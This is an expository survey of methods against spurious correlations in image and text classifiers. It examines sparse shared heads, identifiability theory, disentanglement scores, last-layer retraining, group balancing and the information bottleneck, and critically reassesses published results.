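Fumero and colleagues use an approximation to this gradient.

An L1 penalty can hold a head's weight on a feature at exactly zero, even when the backbone changes slightly. The feature then contributes nothing to the query predictions, and a slight improvement to it would not bring it into use. As a side effect, a feature that no head in the batch uses gets no training signal of its own, although it may still change because it shares earlier layers with features that are used. The effect is weaker in the experiments on real data, where the heads come from 50 to 100 steps of the Adam optimiser, which tends to leave weak weights near zero but not exactly there.

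After training, the backbone stays fixed. For each new task, the experimenter fits a fresh head under the L1 penalty, usually without the sharing penalty.

### Why the tasks are small

Fumero and colleagues keep the support and query sets small so that some tasks will, by chance, lack the spurious correlations in the full dataset. The sharing penalty then favours core features, which are useful in every task, over spurious features, which are useful in only some.

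Small tasks break up weak correlations more often than strong ones. For example, if a cue matches the label 60% of the time in a yes/no task, it will match 12 or fewer of 25 randomly sampled examples about 15% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a sample of 250, the chance that it matches half or fewer is below one in a thousand.

Random support sets do much less to counter strong spurious correlations than weak ones. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images. A random support set of 25 images contains no exceptions to this pattern 28% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time and three or more 13% of the time. The background becomes uninformative only if about half of the 25 images are exceptions, which happens in fewer than one set in a billion. The query sets come from the same images, so on average the background is as useful to the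 backbone there as it is in ordinary training. This mechanism alone can therefore hardly explain any improvement in accuracy on Waterbirds.

Datasets with many classes offer a better mechanism because their tasks can contain different sets of classes. A pasture background helps distinguish cows from camels but not cows from sheep, so a task with cows and sheep but no camels pushes the backbone towards learning shape. OfficeHome has 65 classes and more than eight million possible sets of five, while PACS has seven classes and only 21 such sets. A dataset with two classes has only one possible set, so its tasks differ only in which examples they contain.

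### When do sparse tasks reveal the factors?

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which, with unlimited data, every solution that fits must recover the true factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order. Locatello and others had already proved that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the factors, so some supervision is necessary. Lachapelle and colleagues and Fumero and colleagues worked at about the same time on getting this supervision from the labels of many tasks that each depend on only a few factors.

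An example shows why several kinds of task are necessary. Suppose there are three factors, position $p$, size $s$ and angle $a$, and each label is a weighted sum of two of them. Some tasks use $p$ and $s$, and the others use $p$ and $a$. Replace the features $(p,s,a)$ with $(p,\ s+p,\ a)$. A head for the label $3p+2s$ can output $1\cdot p+2\cdot(s+p)$, which still uses two features. The tasks on $p$ and $a$ are unaffected. Every head is as sparse as before, so a limit on the number of features can't distinguish the mixed representation from the true one.

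If some tasks use $s$ and $a$, the mixture $s+p$ makes their labels take more features to express. The label $2s+a$ has to be written as $2(s+p)-2p+a$, which takes three features instead of two. Lachapelle's theorem generalises this into the condition that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. The original two kinds of task fail this condition because all of them use $p$.

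The weights within each kind of task also have to vary. Suppose every label that depends on position and size is either $p+s$ or $p-s$. Each head then needs only one feature if the backbone's features are $p+s$ and $p-s$, but two if they are the true factors $p$ and $s$, so sparsity favours the wrong features. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, among tasks that use the same factors, any particular combination of weights has zero probability, as does any fixed linear relation between the weights.

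The theorem applies to infinitely many tasks, where each head can use no more features than the true head for its task. Any backbone that achieves the lowest possible loss under this limit is disentangled. Nobody knows how many features the true heads use, so the practical method replaces the limit with a penalty that drops a feature for all classes of a task at once.

The two results rest on different assumptions. The first column below describes Fumero et al.'s proposition, and the second describes Lachapelle et al.'s theorem.

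| | Sparsity and sharing | Sparsity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and images | A smooth, invertible function turns factors into images | A function computes factors from images and need not be invertible |
| Relations between factors | Independent | Dependence allowed |
| Factors and labels | Any function of the task's factors | A linear function of the factors sets the label's distribution |
| Variety of tasks | Some pairs of tasks share exactly one factor, or single out a factor by their difference | Tasks without a given factor cover all the others, and weights vary |
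| Number of factors | May be unknown, with an extra assumption | Known |
| What is recovered | Each factor, up to a one-to-one transformation | Each factor, up to rescaling |

The proposition in the first column also assumes that no other set of factors would produce a task's labels. This presumably means no smaller set, since adding an irrelevant factor never changes a label.

Its conditions on the tasks are looser and allow the first example above, in which the tasks on $p$ and $s$ share only position with the tasks on $p$ and $a$. In that example, the mixed feature $s+p$ is correlated with $p$, so it is ruled out only if the learned features must be independent of one another, as the true factors are. The training objective has no term that encourages independence. The proposition therefore shows that the data contain enough information to recover the factors, but it doesn't guarantee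 that this training will recover them. Fumero and colleagues say that the proof does not entail a specific method, and that its assumptions probably fail on real data, where a single set of true factors may not exist.

Fumero and colleagues regard allowing for an unknown number of factors as their main advance over Lachapelle's theorem, which assumes that the learned and true representations have the same number of features. This would be an important advance because nobody knows how many factors a collection of photographs has. For a backbone with more features than factors, they assume that the learned features and the true factors have equal mutual information with the labels. This assumption looks too weak to exclude duplicate features, since adding a second copy of a factor leaves the mutual information unchanged. To reach a contradiction, the proof has to infer an equal number of features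 in use from equal information, which does not follow. The case for the sharing penalty when the number of factors is unknown therefore rests on experiments.

Both theorems are about finding the coordinates, and both assume that a task's own factors contain all the information about its label. They therefore don't cover a spurious feature that stays informative once the core features are known. Coloured MNIST breaks this assumption. Its labels are partly random and the colours depend on the labels, so colour helps to predict the label even when the digit is known. A sparse head fitted to the training data would still favour colour, even with one clean feature for colour and another for the digit.

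### The disentanglement score

Testing for disentanglement requires data whose factors are known, which in practice means computer-generated images or objects photographed under controlled conditions. The usual score is DCI, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018. An experimenter trains a model to predict each true factor from the learned features and records how much each feature contributes to each prediction. The score has three parts:

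- Disentanglement is high when each feature contributes to only one factor.
- Completeness is high when each factor draws on only one feature.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the features predict the factors.

The first two scores, disentanglement and completeness, are computed from entropy. If a feature's contributions to three factors split 80%, 10% and 10%, their entropy is 58% of the maximum, so the feature scores only 42 out of 100 for disentanglement. Two features that exactly copy the same factor would each score 100 for disentanglement, and only completeness would fall.

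Fumero and colleagues trained networks on random tasks from four datasets, with and without the two penalties. One example task is to decide whether an image shows a big object on the left.

| Dataset | Disentanglement, without → with | Completeness, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites | 16.6 → 69.9 | 17.5 → 72.3 | 94.4% → 95.8% |
| 3D Shapes | 44.4 → 87.7 | 39.1 → 88.4 | 96.2% → 95.8% |
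| SmallNORB | 16.5 → 55.8 | 12.9 → 63.2 | 96.1% → 95.6% |
| Cars3D | 60.5 → 92.3 | 50.8 → 57.1 | 99.8% → 99.8% |

The appendix gives 60.5 instead of 55.8 for SmallNORB, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The penalties greatly improve disentanglement and leave accuracy on the training distribution almost unchanged. But completeness hardly rises on Cars3D. Each feature mostly tracks a single factor, but the factors are still spread over several features, the kind of duplication the sharing penalty was meant to remove.

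### How much sharing is enough

The earlier DSprites experiment, with six features for three factors, also shows what happens when the sharing penalty is too strong. Its 18 fixed tasks formed two groups, one that depended on two of the factors and another that depended on the third factor and one of those two. Other factors could be spuriously correlated with the labels.

| Penalties | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | DCI |
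|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Sparsity | 0.01 | 0 | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and sharing | 0.01 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Sparsity and too much sharing | 0.01 | 0.4 | 30.5 |

On 3D Shapes, sparsity alone gave 67.0 and both penalties together gave 95.9. Across another 15 DSprites models, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 0.2, the correlation between $\beta$ and the score was 0.95.

The entropy of the shares helps to explain both the rise and the collapse. If every head weights its two factors equally, the factor that all the tasks use has half of the total weight and the other two have a quarter each, so the correct solution has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If each group of tasks has its own copy of the common factor, there are four equal shares and the entropy is 2 bits, so merging the copies lowers the penalty. But a backbone that compressed everything into two equally used features would lower it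 further, because the entropy would be 1 bit. When $\beta$ is small, the loss of accuracy outweighs this reduction. According to Fumero and colleagues, the features collapse into a few clusters once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.25.

The caption of the matching 3D Shapes plot suggests that the 71.9 is the disentanglement part of DCI. If so, split or duplicated features can't fully explain the score, because copies don't lower that part, and some features must also have mixed several factors. One possible cause is the recoding into sums and differences. For yes/no tasks about size and position, it lets a head use one feature instead of two, which an L1 penalty favours. But across the two groups of tasks, it uses four features instead of three and raises the entropy from 1.5 bits to 2, so the sharing penalty would discourage it.

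These tasks also fall outside Lachapelle's theorem, because they all use the common factor and a fixed list of 18 tasks can't provide continuously varying weights. The score of 98.8 is therefore encouraging evidence that the training can work where the theorem gives no guarantee. It is weaker evidence about spurious features, because the true factors determine every label in these tasks exactly. No spurious factor can predict the labels better than they do, whereas in Coloured MNIST colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does.

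Sparsity with nothing to balance it has caused a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, which re-code a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin et al. (2024) tested many of these autoencoders on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They found features that seemed to stand for a single property but stayed inactive in some cases where the property was present. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity was not enough to fix this, and they suggest that the cause is promoting sparsity when features occur together. Autoencoders limit the features active on each input, whereas sparse heads limit the features used for each task, so the finding is a parallel rather than a direct test.

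### New combinations of familiar factors

If the features correspond to separate factors, a head should be able to combine them for tasks more complicated than any in training. Fumero and colleagues tested this on AbstractDSprites, another synthetic dataset. They trained one network with the penalties and one without, on tasks that depended on at most two factors. They then measured accuracy on tasks that depended on more factors, using 100 random tasks for each number of factors.

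| | Training distribution | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalties | 88.7% | 72.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| With both penalties | 93.2% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Gain in points | 4.5 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 16.9 |

Guessing would score 50%, because the examples are balanced between yes and no. On tasks with five factors, the network without penalties beats chance by only ten points, while the penalised network beats it by nearly 27. The penalised network was already 4.5 points ahead on the kind of task it had trained on, so the added factors explain only part of its lead. But the lead grows with the number of factors, as one would expect if the penalised features are easier to recombine. With only one network of each kind, it is hard to say how much the figures would vary between training runs.

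This is the most direct evidence that sparse, shared features help with a new task, but the test images come from the same source as the training images. In a new domain, the task is usually familiar but the images look different. Fumero and his co-authors also report gains on photographs, comments and tissue images from shifted distributions, but nobody can check whether disentanglement is the cause because the true factors of those data are unknown.

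### Correlated factors and the choice of penalty

Real factors often occur together, as cows and pasture do, so a method that needs independent factors would be of limited use. Lachapelle and colleagues tested for this limitation on 3D Shapes. Each label was a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise, and they varied how strongly the factors were correlated. They compared heads fitted with an L1 penalty with heads fitted with a squared penalty. A third method applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates, to the features learned with the squared penalty.

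At suitable penalty strengths, the L1 method matched or beat the other two in every setting, and it remained accurate when the correlations were strong. Independent component analysis, which assumes that the factors are independent, did much worse when they were strongly correlated. The L1 result is most relevant to spurious correlations, because it suggests that sparse tasks can separate an animal from its usual background even when the two often appear together. This separation requires tasks that depend on only one of them. If every task in the training data is about animals, no label trains the backbone to represent the background separately.

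In these experiments, all three methods found features equivalent to the true factors up to a linear re-coding, except under very strong penalties. An unrestricted linear head predicts equally well from any such features, so its accuracy on held-out data can't show whether the factors are disentangled. For example, the DSprites networks in the first table had disentanglement scores of 16.6 and 69.9, but their accuracies differed by only 1.4 points. Lachapelle and colleagues say this is why the penalty is difficult to choose, and they did not try to solve the problem. Validation accuracy may reveal a penalty so strong that it destroys useful features, but it is a poor guide to whether a weaker penalty has disentangled the factors.

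In practice, these methods also apply one penalty strength to every task. Lachapelle's formulation allows a different strength for each, but the experiments all used the same one. Fumero and colleagues call their use of a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the main limitation of their method, since tasks may differ in how many features they need and how many they can share.

Lachapelle and his co-authors also tried sparse heads on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing how well a model learns new classes from a few examples. The backbone had about 16,000 features, and each head learned from at most 25 examples. A moderate penalty, at a sparsity of around 30%, left accuracy on new classes about the same as with dense heads, and stronger penalties reduced it. Fumero and colleagues report a comparison with one example per class, in which their own method scored 60.1%, Lachapelle's scored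 54.2%, and MetaOptNet, the dense method that Lachapelle's team had adapted, scored 62.6%.

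## Do sparse heads do better on real unseen domains?

The main test of a sparse, shared representation on real data is its accuracy in a new domain. Fumero and colleagues ran this test on six benchmarks. Their method changes how the backbone is trained and then fits a sparse head to it, so any improvement could come from a better backbone, a sparser head or both. Experiments that keep an ordinary backbone and change only the head help to separate these effects.

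### Accuracy in new domains

Fumero and colleagues fitted the final sparse heads to class-balanced samples from the training domains. For images, the backbone is a ResNet-50 initialised with ImageNet weights. The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain, averaged where there are several choices of unseen domain.

| Benchmark | ERM | CORAL | Sparse, shared features | Gain over ERM in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
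| PACS | 85.7% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 1.8 |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 68.7% | 70.9% | 3.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 59.5% | 74.1% | 3.8 |

The method beats ERM on all four benchmarks, though three older methods do slightly better on VLCS. The scores compare it with baselines available in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how it would rank today.

On PACS, the gain comes from cartoons and sketches, where accuracy rises by four to six points. Accuracy stays at 97.8% on photographs and falls from 88.1% to 86.7% on art. On OfficeHome, it improves for all four kinds of image. Fumero and colleagues chose the strengths of their two penalties on PACS and reused them for VLCS and OfficeHome, so the OfficeHome gain doesn't come from tuning the penalties to that benchmark.

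Of these three benchmarks, OfficeHome has the most varied tasks and the largest gain, while VLCS, whose tasks all contain the same five classes, has the smallest gain. This fits the idea that varied tasks push a backbone towards core features. But three benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, and Camelyon17 has the largest gain of all even though its tasks always contain the same two classes.

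The Camelyon17 gain is also the least certain. ERM's accuracy there varies by several points between training runs, and Chen and colleagues later obtained 74.3% with ERM, slightly more than the sparse method's 74.1%. Fumero and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but this probably measures variation from refitting the head, since that is what they repeated on other benchmarks. If so, it leaves out variation from retraining the backbone.

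It is also unclear whether ERM kept its original head. Fumero and colleagues say that they replaced the baseline networks' heads with new ones, fitted on the same data as their own heads. But their ERM averages for PACS and OfficeHome are identical to those published in DomainBed, and their ERM scores for Camelyon17 match those in *WILDS*, which suggests that they copied the scores. If so, ERM kept its original head, and the gains in the table would combine the effects of a new backbone, a sparse head and a class-balanced sample.

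### Rare groups

The improvements are larger on the two benchmarks that test rare combinations of familiar features. On Waterbirds, nearly all of the gain is in the two groups whose background doesn't match the bird.

| Group | ERM | Sparse, shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.0% | 95.5% |

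Fumero and colleagues give the averages as 81.3% and 90.5%. The plain means of the four groups are 78.0% and 88.3%, which is about the same gain.

The ERM network in this comparison was weak. Sagawa and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ERM, but an ERM network from 2022 reached 74.9%, above the sparse method's 73.0%. The sparse method clearly improved on the ERM network that Fumero and colleagues used, but a well-trained ERM network could do as well on the worst group.

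On CivilComments, the sparse method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.5% with ERM to 75.5%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.2%. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training where the sparse method does not, reached 69.0% on its worst group. The sparse method correctly classified about 91% or 92% of non-toxic comments whichever identity they mentioned, while Group DRO ranged from 72% to 93%. Group DRO did better on toxic comments that mention Black people, the sparse method's worst group, with 79.6% against 75.5%.

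### New domains with a few labels

Fumero and colleagues also fitted heads to a few labelled examples from the new domain. This is an easier problem than domain generalisation, but it shows how well the features adapt. With one example per class, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.5% on PACS, from 56.4% to 58.4% on OfficeHome and from 59.7% to 68.2% on VLCS. With ten examples per class, the gains were 2.5, 1.0 and 3.3 points respectively.

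The large VLCS gain comes mostly from two collections where the ERM features did badly and results depended heavily on which examples were drawn. On LabelMe, for example, accuracy averaged 32.7% with ERM features, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and 51.0% with the sparse method. The PACS results with five examples per class are doubtful because three of the sparse method's four scores, including their standard deviations, are identical to its scores without any examples from the new domain.

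### Fourteen mixtures of styles

One experiment on PACS counts the features that each head uses. There are 14 ways to choose one, two or three of the four styles. Fumero and colleagues treated these mixtures as tasks, fitted a sparse head to data from each and measured the head's accuracy on a target style, such as sketches. They also fitted a head to the target style and compared the active features of the two heads, using

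$$\text{shared fraction}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the set of features active in the task's head and $B$ is the set active in the target's head. If one head uses 40 features, the other uses 50, and 30 of these are the same, the fraction is 30/60, or 0.5.

The correlation between this fraction and accuracy was 0.975 when sketches were the target. The sparse method also used fewer features than ERM and kept its accuracy on the mixtures where ERM did worst. Fumero and colleagues conclude that their backbone learns general features that transfer well, and report similar results for the other three styles.

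The correlation is weaker evidence about unseen domains than it looks. If each of the 14 mixtures appears once, seven of them contain sketches, including one that contains only sketches. Heads fitted to those seven have learned from labelled sketches, so they should resemble the target's head and classify sketches well. The difference between mixtures with and without sketches could produce a high correlation even if overlap did not predict accuracy among the seven mixtures without them. A fairer test would measure the correlation using only the mixtures without sketches.

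The shared fraction also measures how much the heads' features overlap, not how few features each head uses. Two dense heads that used every feature would score 1. A high correlation therefore suggests that relying on features that suit the target helps, which most opponents of minimality would accept.

The comparison with ERM doesn't isolate the number of features either, because it puts the same kind of sparse head on two different backbones. To test minimality itself, an experimenter would keep one backbone, vary the strength of the head's penalty and record how accuracy in the new domain changes with the number of active features.

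### A sharing penalty at a new hospital

Another run on Camelyon17 comes closer to that test. The benchmark has two unseen hospitals, one for validation and one for the final test. Fumero and colleagues normally drop the sharing penalty when they fit a head after training, but they kept it in this run.

| Backbone and head | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
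| ERM | 93.2% | 84.0% | 70.3% |
| Sparse, shared features | 93.2% | 89.9% | 74.1% |
| The same, with the sharing penalty on the new head | 90.4% | 84.0% | 85.5% |

The penalty raised accuracy at the test hospital by 11.4 points, three times the gain of the method's standard version over ERM. It lowered accuracy at the validation hospital by 5.9 points, back to ERM's level.

Standard tuning would not have selected this setting, because accuracy at both the training hospitals and the validation hospital is highest without the penalty. Leaving the penalty out gives 74.1% on the test, so the 85.5% is evidence that a better head exists for this backbone. Validation on a single unseen hospital can mislead, because the best penalty for one hospital may be wrong for the next.

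Someone who cared most about the hospital where the model does worst would still prefer the stronger penalty. It raises the lower of the two unseen hospitals' accuracies from 74.1% to 84.0% and narrows the gap between them from nearly 16 points to 1.5. But choosing the penalty for that reason requires labelled data from both hospitals, so a fair test would then need a third hospital.

Fumero and colleagues attribute the gain to the penalty keeping features that the training hospitals share and removing those specific to one hospital. That could happen if they fitted heads to several hospitals' data as separate tasks. If they fitted a single head to pooled data, there were no other tasks to share features with, and the entropy term would only concentrate the head's weight on fewer features. The run would then directly test a sparser head on a fixed backbone. However, they say only that the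 penalty was greater than zero, and do not report how many features stayed active.

The effect also seems to depend on the backbone. On tasks from miniImageNet, increasing the sharing penalty after training improved accuracy with a backbone trained under that penalty, especially when the tasks had many classes in common. The same increase lowered accuracy almost steadily with a backbone from prototypical networks, a method that classifies images by their distance from each class's average. Training under the penalty apparently arranges the features so that a head can later rely on a few of them. A sparse head may therefore work poorly with a backbone trained without one.

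### New heads for ordinary networks

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the ordinary backbone and changed only the head. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM, discard its head and freeze the backbone.
2. Take held-out data with group labels, keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others.
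3. Fit a new linear head to this balanced set with an L1 penalty.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times with different random draws, and average the weights of the ten heads.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model predicts how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

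| Benchmark | ERM | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

In 2022 these scores were among the best for any method, and the new head needed group labels only for the held-out data. But it lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

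The new heads worked because the ordinary backbones already contained good core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its head relied too much on the background.

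Much of this knowledge came from pretraining. On Waterbirds, a backbone trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new head, while one trained from scratch reached only 53.9%. Pretraining mattered far less on CelebA, a much larger dataset, where a backbone trained from scratch reached 85.0%.

A new head also can't recover a core feature that the backbone has barely learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new head could not separate cars from trucks accurately. In Chen and colleagues' theory, this is why the quality of the features from ordinary training limits what later steps can achieve.

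### Sparsity or balance

Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the L1 penalty, which helps to show how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

| Head on the ordinary backbone | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| New, on balanced data, without an L1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| New, on balanced data, with an L1 penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from refitting on balanced data. Without the sparsity penalty, refitting gives 12.8 of the 18.0 points gained on Waterbirds and 39.1 of the 41.4 gained on CelebA. The penalty adds the remaining 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA.

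The remaining gain may have little to do with spurious features. On Waterbirds, the balanced set has about 500 examples and the backbone has 2,048 features, so many heads could fit the set perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues say they used an L1 penalty for this reason. A squared penalty would also restrict the choice of head while keeping all the features, but their ablation did not include one. The result resembles the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which sparsity helped when examples were scarce.

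Results from averaging heads support the same conclusion. An average of several sparse heads uses every feature that any of them uses, so it is usually less sparse than each head alone. On CelebA, a single head reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, and an average of three reached 88.6%. This gain is larger than the one from the L1 penalty, even though averaging adds features.

When they had more data, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a squared penalty. They fitted this new head to tens of thousands of images from an existing dataset that places objects on random backgrounds. When they changed only the background of a test image, the new head kept its prediction 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a head fitted to the original images. A dense head can therefore learn to rely less on backgrounds if the backgrounds in its training data are unrelated to the labels.

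In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and others found that refitting the head on a random held-out part of the training set could improve worst-group accuracy, even though the same groups were rare in that part. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no sign of neural collapse, their first hypothesis for the gain, within the usual training time on four benchmarks. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards the class average during training. If this had happened, the largest group would have dominated that average and biased the original head, whereas the features of held-out images would not have collapsed.

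Their evidence supports a simpler explanation, that the successful versions worked because they improved the balance between groups. When the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, a new head did no better than the original. Better balance greatly improved worst-group accuracy, and worse balance reduced it. Their retraining procedure used no explicit penalty, so these gains did not require a sparse head.

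A method can improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, which Shikai Qiu and others proposed in 2023, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\,e^{-\gamma\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class, $\gamma$ is a setting and $\beta_y$ compensates for the size of the class. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ gets about 37 times the weight of an example from the same class with $\hat p=0.95$. The network's errors fall mostly in the rare groups, so these groups gain influence.

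Balancing the classes can have a similar effect. Hill and colleagues' version of CivilComments has four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions an identity. The training data contain 55% non-toxic comments without an identity, 34% non-toxic comments with one, 5% toxic comments without one and 7% toxic comments with one. Giving the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight changes these shares to 31%, 19%, 21% and 29%, which is close to an even split.

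Fumero and colleagues fitted their heads to samples with balanced classes, which may explain part of their gain on CivilComments. Balancing probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the head that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted to group-balanced data reached only 70.1% on the worst group, compared with 75.5% for the sparse method. But the two studies used different language models, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the sparse method alone.

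Class balancing does much less on Waterbirds, because about 5% of the birds in each class appear on the wrong background even after the classes are made equal in size. The Waterbirds comparison by Fumero and colleagues therefore comes closest to showing what a sparse head does for an ordinary backbone without group balancing. By their description, both backbones had the same kind of sparse head, fitted to the same class-balanced data. The ERM backbone scored 52.1% on landbirds over water, while theirs scored 73.0%. In that experiment the gap came from the backbone, and a sparse head alone left the ordinary network dependent on the background.

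## Compressing the representation: the information bottleneck

A sparse head can drop a feature, but it can't separate an animal from its background when a single feature mixes the two. An information bottleneck instead acts on the backbone, by limiting how many bits of information its features carry about the input. The number of bits doesn't depend on the basis used to represent the features, so this approach could also avoid the problem of counting features in an arbitrary basis. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek in 1999.

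### The price of a bit

For an input $X$, a label $Y$ and features $Z$, the bottleneck objective is to minimise

$$-I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises all information about the input by $\beta$ per bit. Encoding either shape or background adds to the penalty, and the hope is that the model will keep the shape and drop the background.

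Which feature the information bottleneck favours depends on how much information each gives about the label in training and how many bits it takes to store. In the pooled training data of Coloured MNIST, colour and digit class each take one bit to store, but colour gives 0.39 bits of information about the label and digit class only 0.19. With $\beta=0.2$, a representation that holds only colour scores −0.19, one that holds only digit class scores 0.01, and one that holds nothing scores 0. The objective favours colour, which has the lowest score, and changing $\beta$ cannot make it prefer digit class, because both features take the same number of bits to store.

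### Surrogates for information

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real network, so every method replaces them with something easier.

The label term is easy to handle. Since $I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$ and the data fix $H(Y)$, the network only has to lower $H(Y\mid Z)$. The ordinary classification loss is an upper bound on $H(Y\mid Z)$, so minimising that loss limits how large $H(Y\mid Z)$ can be.

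The input term depends on $p(z)$, the distribution of the features over all inputs, which is unknown. The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and others introduced, replaces it with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, usually a standard normal. The backbone outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature, and the head receives a random draw from that distribution. Then

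$$I(Z;X)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single feature, the cost is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, in units of about 1.44 bits. A feature that ignores the input can have $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and costs nothing. A feature that stores a yes/no cue as $\mu=\pm1$ with $\sigma=0.5$ costs 1.18 bits, although the cue contains at most one. The bound is therefore loose, and it depends on how well the features fit the chosen normal distribution.

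Ahuja and colleagues use an ordinary backbone that always gives the same features for the same input. If such features are discrete, $I(Z;X)$ equals the entropy $H(Z)$, so the entropy can stand in for the information. For continuous features they go one step further. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the highest entropy, so

$$h(Z)\ \le\ \tfrac12\log\bigl(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\bigr),$$

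and they penalise the variance.

This step runs into a known difficulty with mutual information in deterministic networks. If a network maps 40,000 training images to 40,000 different feature vectors, the vectors carry $\log_2 40{,}000\approx15.3$ bits about which image came in, whether they mostly describe shape or colour. With continuous inputs, the information is usually infinite. Adding random noise to the features makes it finite because the noise blurs small differences, but the amount then depends on the size of the noise relative to the features, which the experimenter chooses.

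In theory, the information in a representation does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but surrogates such as a variance penalty do. The variance penalty, like an L1 penalty on the head, depends on the scale of the features. Shrinking the features tenfold cuts their variance a hundredfold, and the head can compensate with larger weights. In one of their main experiments, Ahuja and colleagues applied the penalty to the layer before the output and trained without weight decay, so no explicit term in the loss discouraged this rescaling.

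### Why invariance alone is not enough

Most work that applies bottlenecks to new domains combines them with IRM's requirement that one head be optimal in every training domain. Ahuja and colleagues show when that requirement fails. They distinguish tasks where the core features contain all the input's information about the label (fully informative) from tasks where a spurious feature adds more (partly informative).

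The original Coloured MNIST is partly informative because its colours follow the noisy labels, while CS-CMNIST, a ten-class variant, is fully informative because its colours depend only on the digit. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, since someone labelling a photo of a cow, for example, looks at the cow and ignores the grass. They allow exceptions, such as a blurred animal that the labeller has to guess from its surroundings.

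Their example of a fully informative task has two features, each 0 or 1. The label equals the core feature $x_{\text{inv}}$, and the spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ matches it with a probability $p$ that varies between domains. A linear classifier outputs 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}\ \ge\ \tfrac12(w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}).$$

Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}}>|w_{\text{spu}}|$ classifies all training inputs correctly. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. The two inputs with label 0 score 0 and 0.5, and the two with label 1 score 1 and 1.5. But if the spurious feature can reach 2 in a new domain, perhaps because the grass is greener than any in training, the input $(0,2)$ scores 1. This is above the threshold, so the classifier wrongly gives it label 1.

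IRM cannot exclude this classifier. The classifier makes no errors in any training domain, so no other head could do better in any of them, and it therefore meets IRM's requirement. Adding more domains of the same kind does not change this. In linear regression, by contrast, IRM finds the right rule once there are more than twice as many domains as input dimensions and the domains are sufficiently varied.

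Li and colleagues describe two other ways IRM fails. The first occurs with too few domains. In the linear case, each additional domain can expose roughly one spurious feature. If spurious features outnumber domains, some combination of them looks invariant in training, and the model uses it to reduce its loss.

The second, geometric skew, can occur even when shape predicts every label perfectly. Learning algorithms often favour small weights, and a classifier that separates many examples by shape alone needs larger weights than one that separates a few. If nearly all cows stand on grass, the model can classify most animals by background and use shape only to correct the exceptions. This takes smaller weights overall than classifying every animal by shape.

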